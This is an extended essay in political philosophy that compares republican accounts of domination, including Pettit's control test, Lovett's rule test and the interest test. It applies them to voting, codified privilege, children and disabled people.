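To explain how people who disagree might accept the same constraints, he imagines a small committee that governs a country. Its members have to defend each proposal with considerations that count for everybody, such as fairness, privacy or efficiency, even though people weigh these differently. They may not simply bargain for their own side, and a member who can only say that a proposal would suit his supporters makes himself ridiculous. People who argue in this way about the minimum wage or medical insurance will go on disagreeing, but over time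 they build up shared standards that rule out many policies. In the United States, the rejection of "separate but equal" schooling made the shared standard of equality more definite.

This committee dominates the country however well it behaves, because nothing forces it to behave well. So Pettit adds institutions that make it increasingly hard for the committee to behave badly. They include competitive elections, limits on the political influence of money, independent bodies for tasks where politicians have bad incentives, such as drawing district boundaries, outside audit, and opportunities to challenge the government in courts, in the media and on the streets. A constitution that is hard to amend quickly holds these together. Existing democracies have many of these parts, but Pettit says they rarely have them all working together, and he offers the whole as a guiding ideal.

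Pettit thinks a citizen of a state that came close to passing this test would, in return, have a duty to fight bad laws within the system, without trying to overthrow it. This duty doesn't require obeying every law, and civil disobedience counts as working within the system as long as the protester accepts the conviction and punishment.

### The eyeball test and the tough-luck test

No system of control removes all discretion, so Pettit needs a way to tell when a system has removed enough. He uses one test for relations between people and another for relations with the state.

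Pettit's eyeball test applies to power that one person or group has over another. It sets the standard for the basic liberties, which is that people should be able to look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The standard is local but demanding. If someone would still hesitate, even the most exacting people in her society should be able to attribute it to timidity. Lovett and Pettit warn against using the test to find out whether somebody has power. They compare it with checking a child's spots for signs of recovery from measles, which is only informative if the child had measles. An employee may defer to a colleague whose vote could decide her pay rise, but her deference is no evidence either way about whether the colleague has some other power to interfere with her, such as a hold over where she lives.

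The tough-luck test applies to the state. Every government will sometimes make decisions that hurt a particular person, such as raising her taxes or letting someone build a road past her garden. If the state doesn't dominate her, Pettit says, she can regard such a decision as bad luck, like a natural accident, that gives her no grounds for resentment. People don't resent the weather in the way they resent being at the mercy of another's will.

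The test concerns the reasons for resentment rather than the feeling, since loyal subjects of a despot may never resent him and some people will resent any tax. It works much better on a series of decisions than on one. Suppose a city with four districts has to place five waste dumps. If the first goes to the poorest district, a resident there may well call it bad luck. If all five do, she has reason to doubt that, because a fair lottery would send all five to her district only about once in 1,024 times. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the geology, but she is entitled to hear it and to have someone independent check it.

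### What an assessor should ask

Institutions give people control in different ways. Selectional control is control over who holds the power, most obviously by voting officials in and out. Contestatory control is the ability to challenge what they decide, and disciplinary control consists in the standing requirements, such as giving reasons and opening the accounts, that shape decisions before anyone challenges them. An assessor can look for each with questions like these:

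- Who chooses the holders of the power, and how soon can the people subject to it replace them?
- Can one person challenge a decision without the holder's permission, before someone whom the holder can't dismiss? Has anybody done so and won?
- What reasons must the holder give, and who would notice if they were false?
- Could the holder suspend the election, the appeal or the audit, and who would stop it?
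- Who in practice uses these channels, and what keeps the others away?
- Does anyone subject to the power have good reason to flatter the holder?
- When people lose, are they the same people each time, and has anyone explained why?

Suppose a housing board sets rents for the eight hundred flats a city lets, inspects them and decides which tenants may move to a larger one. Tenants elect five of the board's nine members, so they have a good deal of selectional control. But the board meets on weekday mornings and in one language, and the same thirty retired people attend each time. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* makes a related criticism of Pettit, arguing that equal influence needs measures he overlooks, including a careful choice of electoral system and help for people whose poverty keeps them from standing for office.

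Rents go up by a published formula that an outside auditor checks, so a tenant who dislikes the increase has little ground for resentment. But the board's manager decides transfers, gives no reasons, and hears any appeal himself. Tenants with growing families bring him cakes at Christmas. Tenants have a majority on the board that employs him and still fail the eyeball test, because a majority that could in theory discipline the manager next year doesn't help the family that needs a bedroom now. The board passes on rents but fails on transfers, and an assessor who looked only at the elections would have missed the failure.

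### One voter in a million

The housing board has few enough voters that each has a little influence. In a national election, it is much harder to see how much selectional control one person has.

In a simple model, one person votes alongside others who each choose independently between two options, with an equal chance of picking either. That person's vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. With 101 voters, the chance of this is the number of ways to divide the other 100 equally, divided by 2 to the power of 100, or about 8 percent. With 1,000,001 voters, it is about 0.08 percent. For a large even number n of other voters, the chance is close to the square root of 2/(πn), so multiplying their number by ten thousand divides the chance by about a hundred.

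The model overstates a single voter's chance of deciding the result. If each of the others has a 51 percent chance of choosing the first option, that chance hardly changes for 101 voters, but for 1,000,001 it falls to about one in 10 to the power of 90. Real voters also follow parties, friends and the news, so they don't choose independently. Still, the calculation shows that nobody in a large electorate controls the result the way the traveller controls her friend, and that giving everyone an equal share of control doesn't make that share large.

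Having control need not be the same as having a chance of casting the deciding vote. Suppose that among 101 voters, 60 always vote together and the other 41 always vote against them. No single vote ever decides the outcome, so by this measure all 101 are equally powerless. Yet the 41 lose every time. An assessor who wanted to know whether they had a fair share in control could learn a great deal from the record of who lost, which the probabilities leave out.

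The calculation also treats voters one at a time, though they do much of what they do together. Lovett and Pettit distinguish three ways in which many people can have an effect that none could have alone. Shoppers move prices without intending to. A company acts through an organisation with lasting purposes of its own. A consumer boycott falls in between, since people coordinate for a limited purpose without becoming a permanent body. Following Simpson, Lovett and Pettit call such a group a team, and they think the citizens of a democracy are one. Citizens want different parties to win, but like chess opponents, they share the aim of playing by the rules.

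Contestation depends less on popular support than voting does. Frank Roncarelli could take Quebec's premier to court over a liquor licence without having a majority of the province on his side. For an unpopular person in a large country, the right to bring a case may matter more than the vote, which is a reason not to treat elections as the main evidence of control.

### Simpson's argument that republican freedom is impossible

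Pettit relies on the state to protect people from one another, and on the people, acting together, to protect each citizen from the state. Simpson argues that the second protection destroys the first. Lovett and Pettit restate his argument in ten steps, which reduce to these:

1. A person is free only if something outside the holder's own will controls every power to interfere with her.
2. The state has such a power over every citizen, and only the people can control it.
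3. In the last resort they control it through an ability they seldom use, the ability to join in resisting a government that ignores the constitution.
4. So people who could act together, but are not doing so, can have real power.
5. If they can, then any large enough set of people has the power to overwhelm one person, whatever the law provides.
6. Only self-restraint keeps them from using it, and by the first step self-restraint doesn't count.
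7. So everyone who lives among other people is unfree.

Simpson supports the fourth and fifth steps with a story about three masters and a slave. Any two masters are strong enough to interfere with the slave, but one is not. In one version, the first master is eager to interfere and the other two are too kind to join him. The slave is at the mercy of those two, because he would suffer if either had a change of heart. In the other version, all three are kind, so it would take two changes of heart to harm him. Simpson thinks this makes no difference in principle, because the slave still does well to stay in his masters' favor, and Pettit himself treats having to ingratiate oneself as a mark of unfreedom.

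Simpson's other example is a young Dalit, a member of the group that Indian caste society treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker, but he is clearly in danger when an angry Brahmin looks for someone to help attack him. Simpson then supposes that all the villagers come to reject caste sincerely, and that the Dalit draws water without worrying. Only the villagers' convictions have changed. Simpson asks why their convictions should make the Dalit free if a kind master's convictions don't make his slave free.

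Pettit can't easily reply that domination holds only between two wills, because he needs the people to have a power over the government that no single citizen has. Simpson considers a test for this kind of domination that Kolodny has suggested on the republicans' behalf. We imagine that one agent decides to interfere, hold everyone else's will fixed, and ask whether he would succeed. When all three masters are kind, none of them would succeed alone, so none dominates the slave.

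Lovett and Pettit accept that the people must sometimes act as a team that has not yet formed. But they deny that people who could form a team already have the power of one, just as they deny it of strangers who might gang up on someone. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people living nearby could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it together unless each knows that the other wants to and both know an obvious way to do it, such as a time and a place to meet. In a decent society, neither will dare to ask the other. Lovett and Pettit call people who meet these conditions a capable team, which has the power to interfere even while nobody in it wishes to. The rest are only potential teams and have no such power.

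The people can then be capable of acting together against a government but not against an individual. They can resist an unconstitutional government where citizens know that others will back them, civic groups are ready to organise, and everyone remembers earlier protests that worked. The same norms make it hard to raise a mob against an individual, since others would condemn anyone who tried. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may lack the capacity to resist where the government intimidates them or where they have stopped caring about politics.

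This reply succeeds against the claim of impossibility, because Simpson's argument needs every set of neighbours to have the power of a gang, and most do not. The reply is weaker for the slave with three kind masters. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters are not yet a capable team they don't dominate him, and that his fear reflects the probability that they will become one. That is consistent, but three men who see each other every day could become a team in one short conversation, and it would be strange if that conversation made the slave unfree. The reply also works much better for a random individual than for someone in the position of the newcomer to the racists' café.

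Ingham and Lovett respond differently in their 2019 article on republican freedom and collective action. According to Moen, they distinguish a strong republicanism, which would require the law to punish every uncontrolled interference, from a moderate one. They concede that the strong version is generally impossible. The moderate version requires common knowledge that people who interfere in this way generally suffer for it, so that citizens can treat one another as if nobody would be willing to accept that consequence. A conspiracy could still defeat the law, but that possibility alone doesn't make anyone unfree.

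Moen is not satisfied with either reply. Officials have to enforce the law, citizens have to keep the officials honest, and citizens do so only while certain norms last. Norms change, so everyone still depends on the wills of others. Simpson similarly concludes that freedom needs civic virtue. He seems right, and Pettit's statements that a person must not depend even on others' goodwill are too strong if they apply to whole populations. But a theory on which domination comes in degrees can account for the large difference between a jogger who depends on a hundred strangers not all losing their decency at once and a slave who depends on one man's mood.

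### Is an equal share control at all?

Kolodny's own objection is simpler and more serious. He argues that having an equal share in controlling something is not the same as controlling it. The traveller's friend does what she told him to do. Suppose instead that a club with a thousand members held her passport and decided by majority vote when anyone could travel. She would have as much say as any other member. But if the club kept her at home on a weekend when she had voted to go, it would be odd to say that it was carrying out her will, and odder still if the club had a million members.

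The closest *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* comes to an answer is Pettit's argument that a citizen can reasonably want only an equal share, because in asking for more she would be seeking power over the others.

This shows that she has no right to more control, but not that she has enough. A man in a lifeboat who gets his fair share of too little water has no complaint against the other passengers, but he is still thirsty. If Pettit can say only that the citizen's lack of control is nobody's fault, he has explained why she shouldn't feel wronged but has not yet explained why she is free.

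Pettit can add that his test always required more than an equal share of control. The control must also be efficacious, and the state must act only within constraints that she can accept. In the club, this would mean that the majority could keep her passport only for reasons that every member recognised as relevant, after a hearing, and subject to review. She would be better off, but mostly because of the limits on the majority, and Lovett would count those limits whether or not she had helped make them.

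Kolodny thinks people object to being the social inferior of another person. On his view, an equal say matters because it leaves nobody above anybody else, which it can do without giving people control. Pettit replies that this view can't account for the power of the state as such, because the state is not a person and can hold people in its power even if no official is their superior. That is a fair point against Kolodny's alternative, especially when the state is a distant empire whose officials all follow orders, but it doesn't answer his objection to calling an equal share a form of control.

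Kolodny seems to be right on this narrow point. A citizen can have an equal and effective part in setting the terms of a state's power, with real chances to challenge how the state uses that power. This is much more than the subjects of a benevolent despot have, but much less than the control the traveller has over her friend. An assessor who finds that citizens have such a part should describe it that way, rather than write that each citizen controls the state.

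## What to conclude when the two tests disagree

A power can pass one test and fail the other. Public rules can limit a power that the people subject to it do not control, or those people can control it without any public rules. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| Case | Rule test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional democracy (rules and control) | Largely passes. Courts hold officials to published laws, though the legislature can change those laws. | Passes to the extent that citizens have an equal and effective part in choosing lawmakers and challenging what they do. |
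| Codified group privilege (rules without control) | Passes, according to Lovett. Everyone knows the rules, and independent judges enforce them even against the privileged. | Fails. The subordinate group has no part in making or changing the rules. |
| Friend who keeps the key to a drinker's cupboard (control without public rules) | Fails, or nearly. Only the two of them know the terms, and nobody else enforces them. | Passes. The drinker set the terms and can end the arrangement at a day's notice. |
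| Slaveholder (neither) | Fails. No rule limits what he may do to his slaves. | Fails. His slaves have no influence over him that he has to accept. |

Both tests give sensible results for the democracy and the slaveholder, so we can't use these cases to choose between them. The case of the friend with the key seems to support Pettit, since hardly anyone would say that the drinker has acquired a master, but it is a weak example of control without public constraints. Arnold and Harris suggest in *What is arbitrary power?* that the friend returns the key because he values the relationship. If he stopped valuing it he could keep the key, so the drinker's control depends on the friend's goodwill, and Pettit himself says that control must not depend on the willingness of the person under it. Perhaps the drinker could shame the friend in front of people they both know, but that would be a constraint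 other people know about, which Lovett's widened test can count. Little is at stake in any case, because the drinker can always walk to a shop.

Codified privilege is a much more serious matter, and most of the argument between Lovett and his critics is about it.

### Privileges written into law

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lovett asks us to imagine a society in which one group holds most of the power. It uses this power directly over the other groups, without restraint and for its own benefit. The others are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them impartially. In time the powerful group agrees, since it will write the rules to suit itself and doesn't expect to lose much.

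The reform still makes a difference. Before it, a member of the powerful group could take a poor man's mule because he felt like it. Afterwards he can take only what the code allows, and if the code doesn't let him take mules, the owner can sue and win. Even Blunt, who rejects Lovett's conclusion, grants that impartial enforcement seems to give the subordinate group some power to check its privileged neighbours.

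In 2010 Lovett was willing to say something more startling, that apartheid in South Africa and racial segregation under Jim Crow in the American South might not have been domination if everyone had kept strictly to explicit rules. As they actually existed, both were systems of domination. Under strict rules they would still have been oppressive, but we would have to explain what was wrong with them in another way, for instance by calling them unfair.

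The actual regimes fail the rule test badly. In much of the South, white registrars could decide largely as they pleased who had passed a literacy test for voting, and all-white juries rarely convicted white men of killing black men. Still, it is hard to believe that following the rules would have ended all the domination.

Arnold and Harris make the difficulty clearer with the rule "expel minority students". Suppose a university publishes this rule and applies it to every minority student, and a court reinstates anyone expelled by mistake. The dean has no discretion, so her power over these students is not arbitrary according to the rule test. Yet the students might well have preferred a dean with discretion, who could at least have let some of them stay.

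Lovett can reply that non-domination is one value among several, so a constraint can remove domination and still be unfair or cruel. Arnold and Harris agree that there are several values, but answer that most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice. They argue that saying a constraint eliminates domination is therefore high praise, which this constraint does not deserve.

Their answer only partly succeeds. Someone who thinks of non-domination as one political value, alongside equality and welfare, can easily say that the rule constrains the dean and is also vile. This is harder for Lovett, because in 2010 he identified justice with minimising domination. He can call the rule unfair, but if it leaves nobody dominated, he has trouble explaining why it is unjust.

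### Who decides what the rules will be

Blunt criticizes Lovett by distinguishing the source of a power from its site. The source is what gives someone the power, and it may be personal, like a gun, or social, like the law of slavery. The site is where the arbitrariness lies, either in the dealings between two agents or in the rules that govern those dealings. A slave-owner gets his power from a social institution, but the arbitrariness lies in his dealings with a particular slave, on whom he uses that power as he likes. Under codified privilege, nobody may deal with anyone else as he likes, and the arbitrariness lies in how one group made the rules for all. Blunt thinks Lovett misses arbitrariness in the rules because he looks only at dealings between agents.

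Blunt gives the example of a state that has an established church and bars members of other sects from its best universities. An admissions officer turns away a student from an independent church. She need not be a bigot, since the rules leave her no choice. Blunt calls her an agent of domination because she enforces rules that come from arbitrary power. He denies that she is a dominating agent, because a dominating agent could admit or reject the student as she pleased. This seems a fair description of many people who work in unjust institutions.

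Blunt also imagines a gunman who demands a passer-by's money and brings an accomplice, who will hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots someone who has paid. The passer-by now knows the rule and can count on its enforcement, yet it would be strange to say that he is no longer in anyone's power. The example is a weaker objection to Lovett than Blunt thinks. The gunman made up the rule a moment ago and can change it to demand the passer-by's watch too, and a rule that the holder of power can change at will hardly constrains him.

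In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McCammon calls power "deliberatively isolated" when its holders consult only their own sense of how things should be. A public rule makes each individual's power less isolated, because he no longer decides alone what he may do to others. But if only his group had any input into the rule, the group still decides alone. McCammon adds that reducing the isolation of individuals may even strengthen the group. Under Jim Crow, for example, a law that required separate railway carriages constrained the directors of a white-owned company by taking away their choice to seat everyone together, and it also made segregation harder for black passengers to escape.

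These criticisms are not decisive, because the rule test can take account of who makes the rules. The powerful group in Lovett's story wrote the code, and although no member can change it alone, the group can presumably rewrite it through whatever body makes its laws. Ingham and Lovett now hold that every legislative authority creates a new site of domination, and they can hardly make an exception for one that answers to a single group. So Lovett can say that codification reduced the power of one individual over another but left the group's rule-making power as it was. This verdict is better than the one he gave in 2010 and close to Blunt's.

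They would still disagree only about a case in which nobody has the rule-making power either. Blunt supposes that a lawgiver imposes apartheid on a country and then dies, leaving machines that enforce it impartially and that nobody can reprogram. Not even the privileged group can change its privileges. Blunt tentatively suggests that the system itself might dominate people here, although no agent does. Lovett had imagined an island where all the slave owners realize one night that owning people is wrong, and leave for good. Slavery is still legal there, but Lovett thinks the slaves no longer suffer domination, because nobody is left with the power to interfere with them.

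The machines still interfere, which makes Blunt's case much worse than Lovett's. But if only agents can dominate, the people living under the machines are terribly oppressed without having a master, which seems an acceptable conclusion. Given what he says about the robot state, Pettit would perhaps object that they live under the lawgiver's will. But the lawgiver is dead and can't change his mind, so nobody has to flatter him or guess his mood. In any actual regime of codified privilege, though, somebody alive could repeal the code.

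### Asking more of the rules

A defender of the rule test might try to repair it by requiring better rules rather than adding control. Gowder's distinction between a weak and a strong version of the rule of law could support this. In the weak version, officials must be able to cite a rule for what they do. *Rule of Law* explains why this is valuable. An arbitrary official who is asked why he coerced someone can just say "Because", while an official bound by law has to say something the person can understand, and so treats her as an adult. The strong version also requires reasons that don't exist merely because somebody enacted a rule.

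Codified privilege can pass the weak version and fail the strong one. Gowder thinks that when whites, men or aristocrats use the state to maintain their dominance, they commit the same kind of wrong as a policeman who kicks down doors without a warrant, because both treat the state's power as their own possession. On this view, the expulsion rule resembles a lawless dean's whim after all, because a group has used an office that should serve everyone for its own purpose.

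General wording isn't enough to satisfy the strong version. A literacy test for voters, for example, applies to everyone who wants to vote. *Generality and Hierarchy* points out that there are respectable arguments for such a test in the abstract. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each member, judging independently, is more likely to be right than wrong. So a test that removed the least reliable voters could in theory improve the result. But the chapter argues that no reason of this kind was available to justify the tests states actually used to everyone concerned. Without one, those tests inevitably expressed the inferiority of the people they kept from voting.

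This repair gives the right result for codified privilege, but we would have to judge the reasons for a rule to know whether it makes a power non-arbitrary, which Lovett wanted to avoid. Two people could then agree about how well the courts enforce a law and who can amend it, and still disagree about whether it leaves anyone subject to arbitrary power.

### The interest test

Arnold and Harris willingly accept this consequence. Codified privilege fails the interest test because it serves one group at the expense of the others. Their version of the test, as McCammon reports it, requires that power be forced to track what is good for all of us as citizens.

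One attraction of the interest test is that the expulsion rule fails it no matter who makes the rule. Suppose the university puts the rule to a vote of all its students, and the minority students, a tenth of the total, lose despite having equal votes. Pettit can say that they lacked effective control, because they have every reason to blame the result on someone's hostile will, and that the rule breaks constraints that people ready to live as equals would accept. But Arnold and Harris suspect that control in practice amounts to having a vote. If so, control is only a fair procedure, which can still produce laws that dominate people. They have a point, because Pettit needs something besides equal votes to exclude the expulsion rule, and it is hard to say what that is without mentioning what the rule does to the students.

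Arnold and Harris also doubt that control adds much once people's interests are safe. Suppose someone is deciding whether to stay at home, where she has a say in the laws, or move to well-governed Sweden, where she would have none. The obvious reason to stay is that in Sweden she would depend on politicians' generosity. Arnold and Harris reply that she wouldn't, as long as Swedish law tracks her interests, because such a law would forbid officials to interfere with her arbitrarily. But it wouldn't restrain the people who make the laws. If Swedish voters can withdraw foreigners' protection next year, something has to stop them, and without a vote she can only hope that other people will do so.

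Arnold and Harris take another answer from Patchen Markell, who distinguishes domination from usurpation. Usurpation happens, roughly, when others shut people out of decisions they should have a part in. The foreigner in Sweden may suffer usurpation even if nobody dominates her. On this view, Pettit has noticed a real injustice but given it the wrong name. That may be so, but renaming the injustice doesn't protect her from what voters may decide next year.

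The standard objection to the interest test is that it reduces freedom to the common good. Lovett argues that if power counts as non-arbitrary when it serves the common good, then once we know what the common good is, we no longer need a separate theory of domination. McCammon answers that we would still need to know how to make power serve that good reliably, whoever held it. His answer preserves part of the theory, since a benevolent despot would still fail the test. But the test's verdicts would still depend on what we thought was good. Suppose two neighbours agree about who voted for a Sunday closing law, who can challenge it and how the courts apply it, but only one thinks a shared day of rest is good for everybody. Under the interest test, they would have to disagree about whether the law makes shopkeepers unfree, even though they agree on every fact about anyone's power.

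Because people disagree about the common good, some will also experience a government acting in its name as imposing someone else's will. Victoria Costa suggests defining the common good only by what it excludes, which is actions that are wrong on their face. Domination might then be the power to worsen people's choices in ways that are immoral by common-sense standards. But common sense can itself be a product of domination. Under Jim Crow, many white people thought it was common sense that segregation was acceptable.

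In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) tried to avoid these disputes by counting only the interests that people are ready to avow, whether or not they ought to avow them. Which interests these are is a question of fact, so the two neighbours could settle it by asking the shopkeepers.

Whose interests count depends on who has the power. A private person must be forced to track the interests that the person he interferes with is ready to avow. If a husband takes his wife's wages to build a village school, he may serve an interest that the whole village avows, but he dominates her unless something forces him to track her interests. A state must be forced to track the interests that citizens avow in common. It first rules out policies that conflict with those interests. Several will normally remain, and the state must choose between them by a procedure that also conforms to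 those interests, such as a parliamentary vote or a referendum.

Pettit described interference that meets his interest test as controlled by the person who suffers it. He compared the interferer to the sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast on his own orders. So Pettit's interest test was already a kind of control test. Arnold and Harris take it furthest from control by appealing to what is good for citizens.

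Pettit's version also has a problem, which he admits. In a society with a widely shared religious belief that husbands should rule their wives, people may not be ready to avow any common interest in ending that rule. The husbands would still dominate their wives, but the state would have no authority to stop them.

Codified privilege could exploit the same weakness. A code that has lasted for three generations may teach the subordinate group to want nothing more than its fair enforcement. If independent judges then force the rulers to satisfy this modest wish, the regime seems to pass, and it passes because it has taught its subjects to expect so little. Cécile Laborde's proposal to count what people have reason to value would avoid this result, but it would also bring back the argument about what is good for them. (Neither infants nor animals can avow an interest at all, so the test would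 need a different form for them.)

The interest test therefore works better as a check on the other two tests than as a replacement for them. If a group says year after year that it is doing badly, even though the rules look sound and the elections look fair, an assessor should look again for what she missed.

### Three ways to combine the tests

One could require a power to pass both tests. Of the four cases in the table, only the democracy could pass. This has some appeal, since elections do little for someone whom the police can beat without consequence. But the requirement would also count the friend with the key as a dominator. We could avoid that by applying it only to states, employers and other institutions, but we would then have to explain why they are different, perhaps because they have more power and are harder to leave.

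Requiring both has a more serious drawback in the case of codified privilege, because the society fails the combined test both before and after the reform. A subordinate group that can't yet win a share of power may still be able to win independent judges, and the combined test wrongly implies that people who risked a good deal to get them achieved nothing.

A more promising combination requires control only over rule-making power and judges the use of power under those rules by the rule test. Pettit's most recent account of the state comes close to this. He thinks citizens can deal with what he calls corralling power, the power to force people into a territory or keep them there, by upholding a constitutional ban on stopping people from leaving. To guard against the state's power to single people out, he wants laws that are universal in form, fairly stable and interpreted in the same way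 by different agencies, which probably requires an independent judiciary. He turns to elections and public challenge only to deal with the power to choose what laws to impose. Where one citizen has power over another, he says that law is enough because its presence alone protects people, as antibodies do. The match is not exact, since Pettit also expects the people to uphold the rules that bind officials, whereas Lovett doesn't mind who does that as long as somebody reliable does.

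This combination gives sensible verdicts on all four cases. Under codified privilege, the judges and admissions officers need not dominate anyone, but the group that keeps lawmaking to itself does. The drinker is not dominated by his friend, because he set the terms his friend follows. Slaves are dominated, because they have neither rules to protect them nor a part in making them. Citizens of a democracy have both, so they are not dominated to the extent that the democracy works.

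It also has drawbacks. Officials often make rules while applying them. A benefits office that must help people "in genuine need" has to decide what that means, and its internal guidance may matter more to claimants than the statute does. Requiring claimants to share control of the guidance would soon extend the control test to most of what government does, but exempting the guidance would leave much rule-making outside their control. An equal share in making the rules also doesn't protect a minority that always loses, such as the students who were outvoted on their own expulsion. The tough-luck test is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if someone notices the pattern and can act on it.

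The last possibility is that rules and control each reduce domination to some degree. McCammon thinks that non-democratic reforms can reduce it, and Ingham and Lovett treat domination as a quantity that good institutions keep as low as they can while keeping everyone equally free. On this view, codified privilege involves less domination than lawless rule by one group but more than constitutional democracy, which is surely the right ranking.

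We have no common unit for the two reductions. Suppose an appointed governor in one town enforces a strict code that leaves him little discretion, while residents of another elect a council every year but its inspectors do much as they please. Neither test provides a way to work out how much discretion a vote offsets. Ingham and Lovett can prove their result because they work within a simple model, which an assessor comparing the two towns doesn't have. Nor does every rule reduce domination, as the law on railway carriages shows. So a verdict by degree is most reliable when a reform changes only one thing.

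Requiring that those affected control the rule-making seems the best of the three options, and degrees of arbitrariness can be used to describe what a partial reform has achieved. In the case of codified privilege, an assessor could then write that members of the dominant group have much less arbitrary power over their neighbours than before, but that the group's power to make the law is as arbitrary as ever. In the case of the expelled student, the assessor would add that the dean shouldn't be blamed for the rule unless she helped to write it or could get it changed.

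## Judging power over those who cannot speak for themselves

The proposal that people should share control of rule-making assumes that they can. Pettit makes this assumption openly, since his theory of legitimacy concerns a state's power over its "adult, able-minded, more or less permanently resident members". That leaves out children, adults with severe dementia or profound cognitive disabilities, foreigners on a short stay, people not yet born, and animals.

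Pettit leaves out foreigners because they are formally free to go, assuming they are citizens of another state, so the state they are visiting doesn't have a monopoly of power over them. They still have to obey its laws, but only because the laws are fair or because other people rely on them. Pettit's reason doesn't cover a refugee with no country to return to, or a baby, who can't leave on their own. If the freedom to leave weakens a person's claim to control, a baby's claim should be stronger than a tourist's.

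We could say that all power over people who can't share in controlling it fails the control test. This is consistent, and less absurd than it sounds if some domination is worth accepting, as Lovett thinks the legislature's is. But the test then gives us no reason to prefer a modern foster parent, whom a social worker may visit every few weeks, to a Roman father, who had the power of life and death over his children. Both adults fail the test because the children control neither of them.

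Saying that the test doesn't apply would be worse. *Republican Children* (Brooks 2024) recounts that Roman law placed everyone in a household except its male head in someone else's power. The head kept his power even if he went mad, because nobody could resign it. A theory that took its idea of freedom from Rome ought to be able to object to this, but it can't if only those capable of control can be dominated.

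The remaining possibility is a proxy, a person or body that acts for a subject who cannot take part directly. A proxy's good intentions can't be enough, any more than a master's can. How much a proxy has to do depends on how much the subject can do for herself, which varies widely.

### Children

In *Republicanism*, in a passage that Brooks quotes, Pettit wrote that children "and perhaps some other categories of people" are in a special position. They need discipline and schooling to become free adults, so they can't have as many undominated choices as adults. But they should enjoy "the standard intensity of non-domination", meaning as much protection against arbitrary power as anybody else. Parents and teachers may interfere a good deal, as long as their power passes the interest test. Since turning to the control test, Pettit has said that his conception of the citizenry doesn't include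 children, so it is unclear what test he would now use for them.

In 2001 the political scientist John Ferejohn used parenthood to question whether republican freedom is always good. Children are in their parents' power, but the relationship is usually one of the best things in their lives. Lovett answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without being valuable in every part. Ferejohn would have to show that family life would be worse if it involved less arbitrary power and nothing else about it changed. Children's rights reduced parents' arbitrary power and family life survived, which suggests the opposite. Perhaps any further reduction would destroy families, but this would only show that non-domination is one good among several.

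Lovett's reply works against Ferejohn, but it leaves open how much further the reduction could go. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that it could go a long way. She thinks neither the rule test nor the control test fits children, because they lack the moral authority to settle public procedures or to control the adults who look after them, so she uses the interest test instead.

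She seems right about the control test but too quick about the rule test. The rule test doesn't require subjects to write the rules. Its difficulty is that no rule can be common knowledge to a baby. Taken literally, the test would imply that no law could make power over a baby less arbitrary, but a law against beating her plainly does. A sensible repair is to require that the rule be common knowledge among the holder of the power and those who would act for the subject, such as a grandmother, a nurse or a neighbour. The rule would then protect the subject only if there are such people and they can see what happens to her.

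Gheaus argues that children have both well-being interests, in things like food, safety, schooling and affection, and respect interests, in acquiring the means to become autonomous and in making the decisions they are already mature enough to make. She finds that the law now protects parents' interests as well. Birth parents get their status automatically, even if many other people would be better parents, and they generally lose it only for proven abuse or neglect. Many legal systems also let parents refuse a vaccination that would benefit the child.

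She mainly criticizes parents' right to exclude other people from their child's life. Parents can dismiss a nanny whom the child loves, forbid a friendship, or move to another city. This right gives them a monopoly on care, which she compares to Pettit's example of the only doctor in an area, whose goodwill everyone may someday need.

Some of this domination has to stay. A parent makes hundreds of small decisions a day, often with no time to think, and some will favour the parent. Monitoring them all wouldn't help, because children need intimacy, and nobody can be intimate under constant inspection. Gheaus concludes that children have an interest in being brought up by people who hold some dominating power over them, but not in having that power used. Ferejohn accepted that the law can't reach far into the home and suggested relying on parents' virtue instead, but Gheaus points out that republicans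 don't usually accept a power-holder's virtue as protection.

She proposes to divide the power by giving every child lasting relationships with several adults, who couldn't shut one another out except for the child's sake. These adults might include state-assigned secular godparents, or the staff of day-care centres that all young children would have to attend. Abuse would be easier to notice, and a child whose parents failed her could turn to someone she already knew. This restores some control, since a nine-year-old can contest what happens at home by going to stay with her godmother. A two-year-old can't do this, so the other adults can only act as her proxies.

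Gheaus perhaps underrates a risk in her proposal. To guarantee every child a godparent, the state would have to decide who is fit to be one and overrule parents who object. Officials who could impose an adult on a family would have a new power over its children. She replies that it is much easier to exclude adults who are likely to do harm than to identify the best parents, which is a fair reply if the vetting is good. Protecting relationships a child already has, such as with a teacher or an aunt, would achieve part of the same result while giving officials much less power.

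Brooks thinks there is no need to concede that parents dominate their children. On his account, parental authority is legitimate and non-arbitrary if it aims at the child's future independence, decreases as she grows up, and stays within boundaries that citizens control through public discussion. He relies on Pettit's point that not every citizen has to take part in every discussion. But an adult who doesn't vote could have done so, unlike a four-year-old. Adults have set all the boundaries on what her parents may do. Those boundaries may be good ones, but if being protected by them counts as the child's freedom, it is hard to describe what she gains at eighteen.

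### Disabled people and the decisions others make for them

People can easily mistake someone nobody has listened to for someone who can't speak. Much of *A life of one's own* (De Wispelaere and Casassas, 2013) concerns disabled people who can say what they want. Employers, relatives and officials have power over them partly because of what others expect them to be able to do. The state often adds to this power while trying to reduce it. Critics of the Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, complained that people had to prove the law covered them before it could protect them, and courts read its categories narrowly.

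De Wispelaere and Casassas also use the interest test, in Pettit's version, but most of their remedies give disabled people control. They favour direct payments, which let a disabled person hire her own assistants, over services that a social worker can grant or withhold. They also want a right, enforceable in court, to challenge any stage of a decision about support, from the assessment of needs to delays in providing help. Officials who expect such challenges have a reason to explain their decisions properly the first time.

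They add that people who have severe difficulty using the courts need advocacy services, because lawsuits take knowledge, energy and patience. *Disability and domination*, which applies republican ideas to people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities, also examines the limits of contestation as a remedy. For many people in this position, the worst power others hold over them is the power to do nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCammon reports Tom O'Shea's worry that a theory about interference can miss this, for instance when nobody will provide transport for someone who can't travel alone. So a description of power over a dependent person should include what the holder can withhold.

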